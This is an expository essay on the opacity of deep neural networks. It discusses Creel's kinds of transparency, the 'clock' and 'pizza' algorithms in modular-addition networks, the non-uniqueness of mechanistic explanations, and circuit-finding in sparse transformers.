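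Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two programs use the same algorithm depends on why someone asks. Suppose one program's output is the input of another. A computer can store the whole intermediate result, or it can save memory by recomputing each character whenever the second program needs it, which can take far longer. An engineer who is short of memory or time would call these different algorithms, but someone with plenty of both might call the difference an implementation detail.

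Fixing one person and one purpose still doesn't give a precise definition of "the same algorithm", because small differences add up. Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks. With 32 papers, the stacks might hold 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 papers each. The method is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds all 32. If doubling the stack size never changes the algorithm, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which hardly anyone would accept.

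A similar chain with finer steps avoids the objection that doubling is a big change. Quicksort, another common method, often leaves short stretches of the list to insertion sort. Programmers can raise the length that counts as short by one item at a time until insertion sort sorts the whole list.

Computer scientists have continued to look for definitions. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so two differently written programs express the same algorithm if they have the same traces. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which reuses the title of an earlier paper, uses a metric, or measure of distance. This seems a promising way to deal with the exam papers, because many small differences can add up to a large one. But the metric doesn't determine how far apart two programs must be to count as different algorithms, which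 would presumably still depend on the purpose.

Functional transparency is still a meaningful idea, since insertion sort and mergesort are clearly different even though no sharp line separates them. But which algorithm a system carries out depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. For handwritten programs, the programmer's intentions usually suggest a level, but nobody had such intentions for the algorithm a network learns.

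### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also compute the same function by different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks used 59 instead of 12, so a person can know the input-output function completely by checking all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs.

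Each network learned to represent every number as a list of values, called an embedding. In many of the networks, the embeddings lay on circles, like the numbers on a clock face. Two networks with such circles could still use them in different ways.

The clock procedure adds angles. On a 12-hour clock each number is worth 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390, which is the same position as 30, so the answer is 1. (Mathematicians measure these angles anticlockwise from the right, but the direction makes no difference to the sum.) The network has no angles to add, only the coordinates of points, so it uses two formulas from trigonometry:

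- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1). The formulas give (0.866, 0.5), which is the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its position matches this point. The answer 1 scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.866.

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), well inside the circle. It lies on a line through the centre at an angle of 15 degrees. The midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line, because all three pairs add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas nearest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza. To find the answer, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

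It can do this without multiplying the inputs together. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network takes the absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate and subtracts the absolute value of the second. For 10 and 3, this gives 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183. A similar calculation along axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27 degrees, close to the right answer's 30 degrees. The answer 1 scores 0.206, compared with 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2.

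Unlike the clock, this procedure can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, but the right answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart. Networks overcome this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs that are opposite on one circle are close together on another. When the researchers reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

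The researchers used this weakness to work out which procedure a network was following. A network using the pizza procedure should give the right answer a lower score when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, whereas distance should make no difference to one using the clock procedure. In one network, the scores varied with distance as expected for the pizza procedure. Once the researchers had isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. They also tested whether the same small change to either input's embedding had the same effect, as it should in the pizza procedure, which depends only on the average of the two embeddings. This was almost exactly true of that network, but not of another that used the clock procedure.

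Which procedure a network learned depended largely on its design. Attention, which controls how much the network takes from each input, can multiply values together, as the clock procedure requires. Weakening attention led networks to learn the pizza procedure instead. Some networks may have used both procedures, on different circles.

The two networks give the same answer to every sum, but their scores favour the right answer by different amounts. If we count the scores as the output, the networks compute different functions, and we can tell them apart by their outputs alone. Marr's top level therefore also depends on how we choose to describe the system.

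Like "Euclid's method", the name "pizza" covers several procedures that someone with a different purpose might want to separate. The circuit that Zhong and colleagues found in a real network was more complicated than the simple version above, so they identify the pizza procedure by its characteristic pattern of scores rather than by any particular circuit.

### Can one network have many algorithms?

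Zhong and colleagues had two clearly described candidate algorithms and a way to choose between them. Researchers more often have one network and look for any algorithm that fits it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one such explanation meets the usual standards.

They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. (A neuron is a unit of the network, and the value it takes during a run is its activation.) The network learned the logical operation XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. People can build XOR from simpler operations in different ways, such as:

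- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These are different procedures because they compute different intermediate values. In the first formula, "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0 whether only A or only B is 1. In the second, the two parts swap values between those cases.

The researchers tested two ways of finding the network's procedure. One starts from the network's possible circuits, meaning the parts that connect inputs to the output. They listed these circuits, ran each by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

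The other way starts from an algorithm and searches the network for it using interchange interventions. In the first formula, when A = 1 and B = 0, "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0, so the output is 1. Replacing the value of "A and B" with the value it has when both inputs are 1 changes the output to 0. A researcher who thinks that certain neurons represent "A and B" can copy their activations from a run with both inputs at 1 into the run with A = 1 and B = 0, and see whether the network's output also changes to 0. An algorithm fits perfectly if it and the network give the same output after every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to its neurons.

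Widening the network's layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

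These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about which algorithm a network carries out. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. In Creel's terms, someone who can't tell which of two sets of neurons carries out an algorithm lacks structural transparency but may have functional transparency. A coarser standard for when two explanations are the same would also merge some of them and lower the totals. Some uncertainty would remain, though, because at least two different algorithms passed the strictest test.

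A better reason for caution is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is very little behaviour that could rule out a wrong explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why. That seems fair, though their own result with several tasks suggests one reason it might disappear.

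### Mappings without limits

In these experiments, each logical operation corresponded directly to certain neurons. In larger networks, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap the value of one coordinate between runs and translate the result back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this translation an alignment map. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

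The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer retains all the information about the input.
- In every layer there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
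- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on each layer retaining all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can therefore in effect look up which input the network received and assign to it the intermediate value the algorithm would have. If a researcher then changes that value, the map can translate the change into activations that lead to the output the algorithm would now give. This works as easily for insertion sort as for mergesort.

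If any map is allowed, the theorem implies that knowing a network's algorithm adds nothing to knowing the function it computes. "This network carries out mergesort" would mean no more than "this network sorts", and functional transparency would be only knowledge of the input-output function. The theorem doesn't imply that a network computes every function, because the algorithm and the network must still give the same outputs.

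Sutter and colleagues argue that their assumptions are reasonable, but admit that the second and third can fail. Their experiments make the result harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity. They used language models with up to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then chooses the other person.

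With a complicated map, the algorithm fitted models of all sizes almost perfectly, including untrained models with random weights. An untrained model has no learned algorithm to find, so the map must have supplied the procedure. In a simpler task, judging whether the inputs were equal within both pairs or unequal within both, complicated maps reached over 80 per cent on untrained networks.

However, one algorithm for the simpler task never did much better than chance with any of the maps tested. It merely copied the first input and then computed the answer in one step. The researchers think their maps were not powerful enough in this case. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so a search for one can still fail.

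### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them. Linear maps gave more believable results in the experiment with names. The fit was poor in the untrained model and improved roughly as the model learned the task.

Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information in a form that such maps can separate. If a network doesn't, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the algorithm is absent. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other forms, including work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think that the information is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do this. Researchers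 had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read information from activations, and never settled it.

Restricting the maps may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched logical operations directly to groups of neurons, without rotation, and found more than one algorithm.

Another remedy is to require a map to work on new inputs. The maps in the experiment with names passed the ordinary version of this test, in which the researchers scored them on sentences kept out of training. But when the new sentences also contained new names, the fit collapsed, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. This check is useful, but somebody has to decide how different the new inputs should be, and a map might fail because it saw too few examples rather than because the algorithm is absent.

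Méloux and colleagues discuss preferring the explanation with the fewest parts. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They have more hope for stricter rules that require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Such rules could make explanations less useful, since a full account of every neuron could be nearly as hard to follow as the network.

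They also consider accepting several explanations at once, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This may be enough for an engineer if each explanation correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it. But with functional transparency we are supposed to know which algorithm the network carries out, and someone who accepts two different algorithms as equally good explanations is no longer trying to find out.

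Comparing rival algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues did with the clock and the pizza, keeps that question open. The two algorithms should produce different scores, and the researchers could check this without first finding a map that made either one fit. But somebody has to think of the rival algorithms. By a strict measure, only about 34 per cent of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing their algorithms to later work.

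## Which kinds of transparency do deep networks lack?

Not every neural network is opaque. The following one takes two inputs, x1 and x2, passes them to two units, h1 and h2, and combines these into an output, y:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2 × h2

The expression max(0, ...) leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0, as many units in deep networks do. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

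| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the network computes exclusive-or (XOR), the operation used in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. It needs the units in the middle because a single perceptron can't compute XOR. To output 1 for either input alone, each of the perceptron's two weights would have to be above the threshold. The threshold couldn't be negative, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0. The two weights would therefore add up to more than the threshold, and the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1.

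Anyone who reads the three formulas has all three of Creel's kinds of transparency. The algorithm is to count the inputs that are 1 and subtract 2 if both are. The weights implement it because h1 is the count, and the −1 in the second formula keeps h2 at 0 unless both inputs are 1. Each row of the table records a run, except for the hardware it ran on. A reader can also predict what the network will do with inputs that aren't in the table. As the sum of the inputs grows from 0, the output rises until the sum reaches 1 and then falls at the same rate, so the inputs 2 and 2 give −2.

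A network with billions of weights performs the same kinds of operation as the small network, but far too many for anyone to follow by hand. Computers can do the arithmetic, so the larger problem is the number of cases to understand. The small network has only three. Its output is 0 when both units are at 0, the sum of the inputs when only h1 is above 0, and 2 minus that sum when both are above 0. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A person also can't easily tell what a unit does if it takes in the outputs of thousands of others whose roles are unknown too.

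### The learning algorithm and the learned algorithm

A person can choose the weights of the exclusive-or network, but training could also find them. If the last weight is −1 instead of −2 and all the others are right, the network outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so it computes OR.

A simple learning algorithm could correct this. After each example, it changes the last weight by 0.2 times the error times the value of h2, in the direction that reduces the error. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and should be 0, so the weight goes from −1 to −1.2 and the output falls to 0.8. The next time, the weight goes to −1.36 and the output falls to 0.64. After twenty such examples, the output is about 0.01, and the network is very close to computing exclusive-or. The other three cases don't affect the weight, because their outputs are already right.

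This is a small version of gradient descent, the method that trains most deep networks. The rule uses only errors and the values of units. It includes nothing about counting ones or checking whether both inputs are 1, so we can know the rule without knowing the procedure that the finished weights carry out.

In a footnote, Creel applies functional transparency to both the learning algorithm and the learned one, and encourages others to subdivide her kinds of transparency where that helps. Separating the two algorithms helps here because the claim that deep networks lack functional transparency is false of the learning algorithm, which people wrote. Creel notes that mathematicians have formal guarantees of what simple perceptrons can learn, and that these rarely apply to deep networks. But people can know which learning algorithm they are using without knowing how well it will perform.

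### Creel and Duede on the learned algorithm

Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. She says that a person with the weights and the input data could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. In this sense, a person can know how the code realises the algorithm, at least for smaller networks. But they still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why other networks classify images differently.

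She is right that tracing isn't enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every network has one for every input. It amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is seldom concise or illuminating. The last row of the table above proves that two ones give 0, but a network that always outputs 0 would pass the same check. Proving that the network computes exclusive-or takes all four rows, and for most networks nobody could list all the rows. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits.

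In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that deep networks lack more kinds of transparency than Creel claims. He agrees that people can inspect every weight, but they generally can't interpret the weights in a way that shows how the parts contribute to the output. On his account, people can't know which algorithm a network carries out because the algorithm developed autonomously during training, so they also can't know how the weights realise it. The network therefore lacks both functional and structural transparency.

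The last step follows from Creel's definitions, since knowing how something realises an algorithm includes knowing which algorithm it is. Duede's explanation of why the algorithm is unknown is less convincing. Training can produce the exclusive-or network, whose algorithm is easy to state, and Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza procedure in a network that had learned it through training. If nobody wrote an algorithm, there is no author or design document to consult, but people may still be able to work the algorithm out from the weights.

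Creel's reasoning also supports a harsher verdict than hers. She infers that functional transparency is missing because we don't know how the learned algorithm "brings about the classification result". But she defines structural transparency as an understanding of how the code brings about the result of the program, so by her definition this is a gap in structural transparency too. We can still trace each path through her small network, but she refused to accept that as transparency of a whole system when Humphreys and Lipton proposed it.

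### Søgaard's test for the causes of opacity

Neither Creel nor Duede isolates the property of deep networks that is responsible. The philosopher Anders Søgaard tries to do so in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*. He considers two kinds of opacity, both of which he counts as functional:

- A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs.
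- A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data.

Doctors can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways. One doctor may point to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, and another may say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already accept as transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse test, which removes the property from a deep network to see whether the network becomes transparent, because opacity may have several causes. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy to read.

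He starts from two kinds of model. One is a small decision tree, such as one that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. (This is exclusive-or again, with "red" and "box" as the inputs.) The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class of training examples and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. If "prize" occurs in 40 per cent of spam messages and 1 per cent of genuine ones, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 40.

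Søgaard tests five properties that people have blamed for opacity:

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | The model has very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly and are not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its weights have no assigned meaning | No | No |
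| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, and their order affects the result | No | Yes |

To illustrate the effect of size, he imagines a naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the result by saying that the four outweigh the two. If thousands of words each count for a little, nobody can keep the explanation in mind, and the same is true of a decision tree with millions of nested questions. But it is still clear where the classifier's probabilities came from, because each is a simple count over the training data.

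The original models show that continuity and nonlinearity alone do not make a model hard to understand. A small naive Bayes classifier uses continuous probabilities and a small tree is nonlinear, yet people find both easy to understand. A short chain of units like those in the exclusive-or network is also manageable. For example, Søgaard describes a chain of two rules that gives x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30.

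On instrumentality, he compares a network's units to compound quantities in science. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. A unit that combines two inputs need not be more mysterious than mass.

Søgaard argues that incremental training contributes to training-opacity but not to inference-opacity. Training usually begins from random weights, so by extraordinary luck a network could start with exactly the weights that another network reached after long training. The two would be identical, so they would be equally inference-opaque despite their different histories. But even a network with two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples changed those weights in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard makes an exception for methods that guarantee the same result whatever the order of the examples, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example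 at a time.

The article's abstract states that each kind of opacity stems from only one of the five properties. The body of the article is more careful. It acknowledges having no proof that size is the only sufficient source of inference-opacity, and presents the claim that no small model is inference-opaque as a bold hypothesis.

### Is size really the cause?

Size alone does not make a model opaque. A million copies of the exclusive-or network, side by side, could compare two strings of a million binary digits and mark every place where they differ. They would have millions of weights, but anyone who knew how one copy works would know how they all work. An expert scrolling through the weights might miss the pattern, but a short program could confirm it. The large models Søgaard discusses are opaque because they have many parts that follow no simple pattern. Opacity therefore depends on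 the length of a model's shortest adequate description, and Søgaard's proposal for reducing it relies on finding shorter descriptions.

Søgaard's hypothesis about small models is also doubtful if they can repeat their steps. For example, a tiny program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. It repeats this until the number reaches 1, then outputs how many steps it took. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, 27 takes 111, and 28 takes 18. There is no obvious way to explain the jump at 27 except by following the steps. Søgaard could reply that the steps count towards size, but then a model's size would no longer be its number of weights. He could also reply that he is discussing only models that pass their input through once, but that would leave out networks with feedback loops, which Creel singles out as especially hard to understand.

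A test that adds one property at a time can also miss causes that work together. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In the exclusive-or network, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. This is easy to remember for two inputs, but with a hundred yes-or-no inputs, the effect of each could depend on the other 99, which have 2^99 possible combinations. Nonlinearity may therefore be harmless in a small model but make a large one much harder to understand.

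Søgaard anticipates part of this objection and replies that not all deep networks have all five properties, since some have no nonlinear units and others use weights with only two possible values. He adds that methods such as online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data arrives, are also large, instrumental and incremental, yet people often consider them transparent. This shows that opacity doesn't require all five properties together, but nonlinearity may still contribute to the opacity of the many networks that have it.

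His results also address a slightly different question from Creel's. People wrote the rule that an enormous naive Bayes classifier uses to combine probabilities, so its algorithm is known, as is the algorithm in the halving-and-tripling example. Both are functionally transparent even if experts can't say in general why they give the outputs they do. Inference-opacity is therefore broader than a lack of functional transparency.

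Training-opacity seems to be in the wrong category. If experts know the learning algorithm but not the order in which it received the data, they don't know what happened on one occasion, which Creel calls run opacity. Half of Søgaard's article therefore seems to be about run opacity, although he says the article isn't about that.

### Other ways of dividing opacity

Several philosophers have proposed other divisions, partly because they want to understand more than the computation. Florian Boge separates how-opacity from what-opacity. Greif takes how-opacity to be a lack of insight into how a model operates, and what-opacity to be a lack of insight into what it represents. Søgaard quotes a passage in which how-opacity concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, which makes it similar to training-opacity. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned, and Søgaard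 relates it only loosely to inference-opacity. Boge claims that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, whereas other learning methods can also be inference-opaque.

What-opacity can remain even when a network has all of Creel's kinds of transparency. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict relapses from two blood tests, and the result is the exclusive-or network. The doctors would know its algorithm, how its weights work and what happened in every run, but they still would not know why patients with exactly one positive test should relapse.

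People can also find out which information a network relies on without learning the algorithm that uses it. In 2018 Chang and colleagues studied networks that searched simulated particle collisions for signs of a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted the data so that one quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer helped to tell those signs from ordinary collisions, and measured how much worse the networks performed. In one version of the problem, the network could no longer tell the two apart once the researchers removed the information about mass. In another, it kept some of this ability until they also removed a quantity related to the particles' directions.

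John Zerilli's terms are closer to Creel's. In a passage that Søgaard quotes, Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it part by part. Zerilli says that linear models remain intelligible even when too large to be fathomable, and that deep networks are neither. Duede includes a third term, tractability, which means that a computer can run the model, and says that the three mirror Creel's division. The match is loose at best. Tractability is not run transparency, because a computer can run a model without anybody knowing what happened in the run.

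Søgaard objects to the link between intelligibility and linearity. A rule that answers "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. In the passage, though, Zerilli claims only that linearity is enough for intelligibility, not that it is necessary, so he could accept both this example and the exclusive-or network. A better objection is that people can generally translate a deep network into a decision tree. If deep networks are always unintelligible, so are the resulting trees, even though decision trees are supposed to be the standard example of transparency. Duede's example of a complex linear model that remains intelligible, the random forest, also counts against the link. Random forests combine decision trees and are not linear, so if they are intelligible, linearity can't be the reason.

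Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, complain that Burrell and Creel concentrate on the inside of a system, although people in different fields need to know different things. They report that researchers who model human vision consider deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because networks can show how something that works a little like a brain might perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations produce a disease, on the other hand, will probably find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine propose three main forms of opacity:

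- **Access opacity** means that people can't locate the relevant elements of a system or tell what role they play in it.
- **Link opacity** means that a system used to model some phenomenon doesn't give scientists the information they need to explain, predict or control that phenomenon, such as its causes.
- **Semantic opacity** means that people can't attach a suitable meaning to the information that a system stores, or to the inferences it performs.

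Access opacity is the form closest to Creel's subject, although it also includes secrecy and people's lack of technical training, which she sets aside. Facchini and Termine divide it between the training sample, the training engine (the procedures by which the system learns) and the learned model. They describe the engine and the model at several levels, from a general specification of what each should compute, through algorithms and programs, to execution on hardware. This improves on applying Creel's three kinds to a network as a whole, because a person can know the training engine's algorithm without knowing the learned model's.

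The training sample can be opaque even to someone who understands both. It may be too large to check, or people may have irreversibly converted the raw data into another form. If a system learns from an open environment such as the web, it is practically impossible to tell afterwards which data influenced it.

Link opacity, like what-opacity, is more a lack of knowledge about the world than about a computation. Greif groups the two together for this reason, and points out that learning about a model's inner workings may not remove them. The biologist in the example might understand every branch of the decision tree and still not know how the mutations produce the disease. Finding out takes more biological research, but calling the tree opaque because it leaves the disease unexplained suggests that people need to inspect the tree more closely.

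Semantic opacity is harder to separate from a lack of functional transparency, because Creel's functional transparency requires knowing high-level rules. To state such a rule for the exclusive-or network, a person has to recognise that h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Someone who knew the formula for h2 but had not noticed this could trace every run and still not know the rule.

### The program or the weights?

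Much of the disagreement about structural transparency arises because "code" can refer to two things in a neural network. One is the inference program, which carries out the forward pass. For the exclusive-or network, this program needs only four instructions. It multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, adds a list of numbers, replaces negative results with 0, and combines the resulting values using a final list of weights.

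The same program computes exclusive-or if the last list is 1 and −2, OR if it is 1 and −1, and AND if it is 0 and 1. Likewise, two larger networks with the same design can use the same inference program even if one recognises birds and the other tumours.

If the inference program is the code, deep networks are not especially opaque. The algorithm is to multiply, add and replace negative numbers with 0, layer after layer, and programmers know how the code does this. The weights are then data that the program reads, so in Creel's terms knowing them would be part of run transparency, as knowing the input is. But if the weights are the code, the algorithm is whatever procedure they make the program carry out. In that case large networks lack functional transparency and, as Duede says, structural transparency.

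Creel uses both meanings in her mixed verdict. Someone who can trace an image through the layers knows how the inference program uses the weights, which Creel describes as knowing how the code realises the algorithm. But her question of why the network classified the image correctly is about the weights, since the same program with other weights would have classified it differently.

There are good reasons to count the weights as code. They stay the same from one input to the next and determine which function the network computes. The inference program resembles an interpreter, a program that reads and executes code in a language such as Python. Someone who understood the Python interpreter perfectly but had never seen the weather program's code would lack structural transparency for that program.

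The comparison isn't exact, because you can look up what a line of Python does in a manual but not what a single weight is for. Søgaard adds that even deciding whether two networks compute the same function can be hard. Ten units in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the output, as long as their connections move with them. These are reasons to expect weights to be harder to read than ordinary code, but they don't make the inference program a better explanation of how the network works.

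How much of the learned algorithm remains unknown depends on what researchers have managed to read from the weights of particular networks. The philosophical debate increasingly involves that research. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) cites Creel, Boge, Søgaard and Zerilli, along with studies of how GPT-2, an early language model, performs the "greater than" comparison and how similar networks add.

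However, a computer can in principle print out every value it computes in a single forward pass. Søgaard contrasts this with a doctor who has only ever seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows and may now diagnose it partly by the eyebrows, perhaps without knowing that she does. Nobody can print out her reasoning. But if transparency requires understanding, as Creel holds, a printout of a forward pass gives only partial run transparency, because people can't say what most of the values mean.

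The table below describes a large network, such as a language model, with its weights counted as the code of the learned algorithm. "People" means skilled people with full access. The last column applies only to the training run and the forward pass, because a program or an algorithm is not a run.

| | Functional: do people know the algorithm? | Structural: do people know how the code or weights realise it? | Run: do people know what happened on that occasion? |
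| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference program | Yes | Yes, apart from ordinary software errors | Does not apply |
| Learning algorithm | Yes | Yes, apart from ordinary software errors | Does not apply |
| Learned algorithm | Mostly no | Mostly no, although they can read every weight | Does not apply |
| Training run | Yes, because it follows the learning algorithm | Yes, apart from ordinary software errors | Only as far as somebody kept records |
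| Single forward pass | Yes for the inference program, mostly no for the learned algorithm | Yes for the inference program, mostly no for the weights | They can obtain every value, but mostly can't say what the values mean |

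## How much of a network's learned algorithm has been read from its weights?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out a network's learned algorithm from its weights and activations. Their best results are for very small networks, such as those that add numbers by the procedures called "clock" and "pizza". For language models, they can explain how the model does some individual tasks, and in 2026 one group divided most layers of a small language model into parts whose jobs people can partly describe.

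### How researchers find and test a circuit

In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, a circuit is a part of a network that can perform a task without the rest. To find one, researchers delete other parts and check whether the network can still do the task. They often delete a unit by fixing its value at its average over many inputs.

In the exclusive-or network, whose output is h1 − 2 × h2, the average of h2 over the four rows is 0.25. Fixing h2 at this average changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The last output, which should be one of the lowest, is now the highest, so the network needs h2 to compute exclusive-or.

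But suppose a researcher studies a task in which the inputs are never both 1. With h2 fixed, the three remaining outputs are all too low by 0.5, and adding 0.5 corrects them. The researcher would conclude that h2 is irrelevant and that the network adds its inputs. That conclusion holds for this task but not for the network in general, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1. A circuit is therefore always defined relative to a set of inputs.

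Researchers can also replace a unit's value with its value from another run, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found that this test can miss essential parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, a model reads Python code and has to remember whether a variable contains a string or a set. They compared pairs of programs that use the same variable name but give the variable different contents. Swapping a unit's value between the two runs has no effect if that value depends only on the name, so the test misses the part of the circuit that carries the name to where the model needs it.

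Gao and colleagues therefore fixed each unneeded unit at its average value. In the opposite test, they deleted only the circuit, and the model did much worse on the task. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, any two values that an explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable, and any unit it treats as irrelevant must be free to take any of its usual values.

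### Networks with few connections

The OpenAI team trained transformers, the usual design for language models, on Python code. A transformer predicts the next token, a word or other fragment of text, from the tokens before it. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

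They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task well. A circuit's nodes are neurons or the channels through which layers exchange values, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

One task is to close a string. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

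1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Where the string should end, an attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier tokens) gives the most weight to the token where the detector was active, which is the opening mark.
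3. The head copies the other neuron's value from that token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

Someone who follows these steps knows the algorithm and which weights carry out each step, and so has functional and structural transparency for this task. This transparency covers very little of the network. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, only 9 of which belong to this circuit. Only some of the nodes have exactly the same meaning throughout the training text.

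Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the result with a threshold. A programmer would probably count instead, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one.

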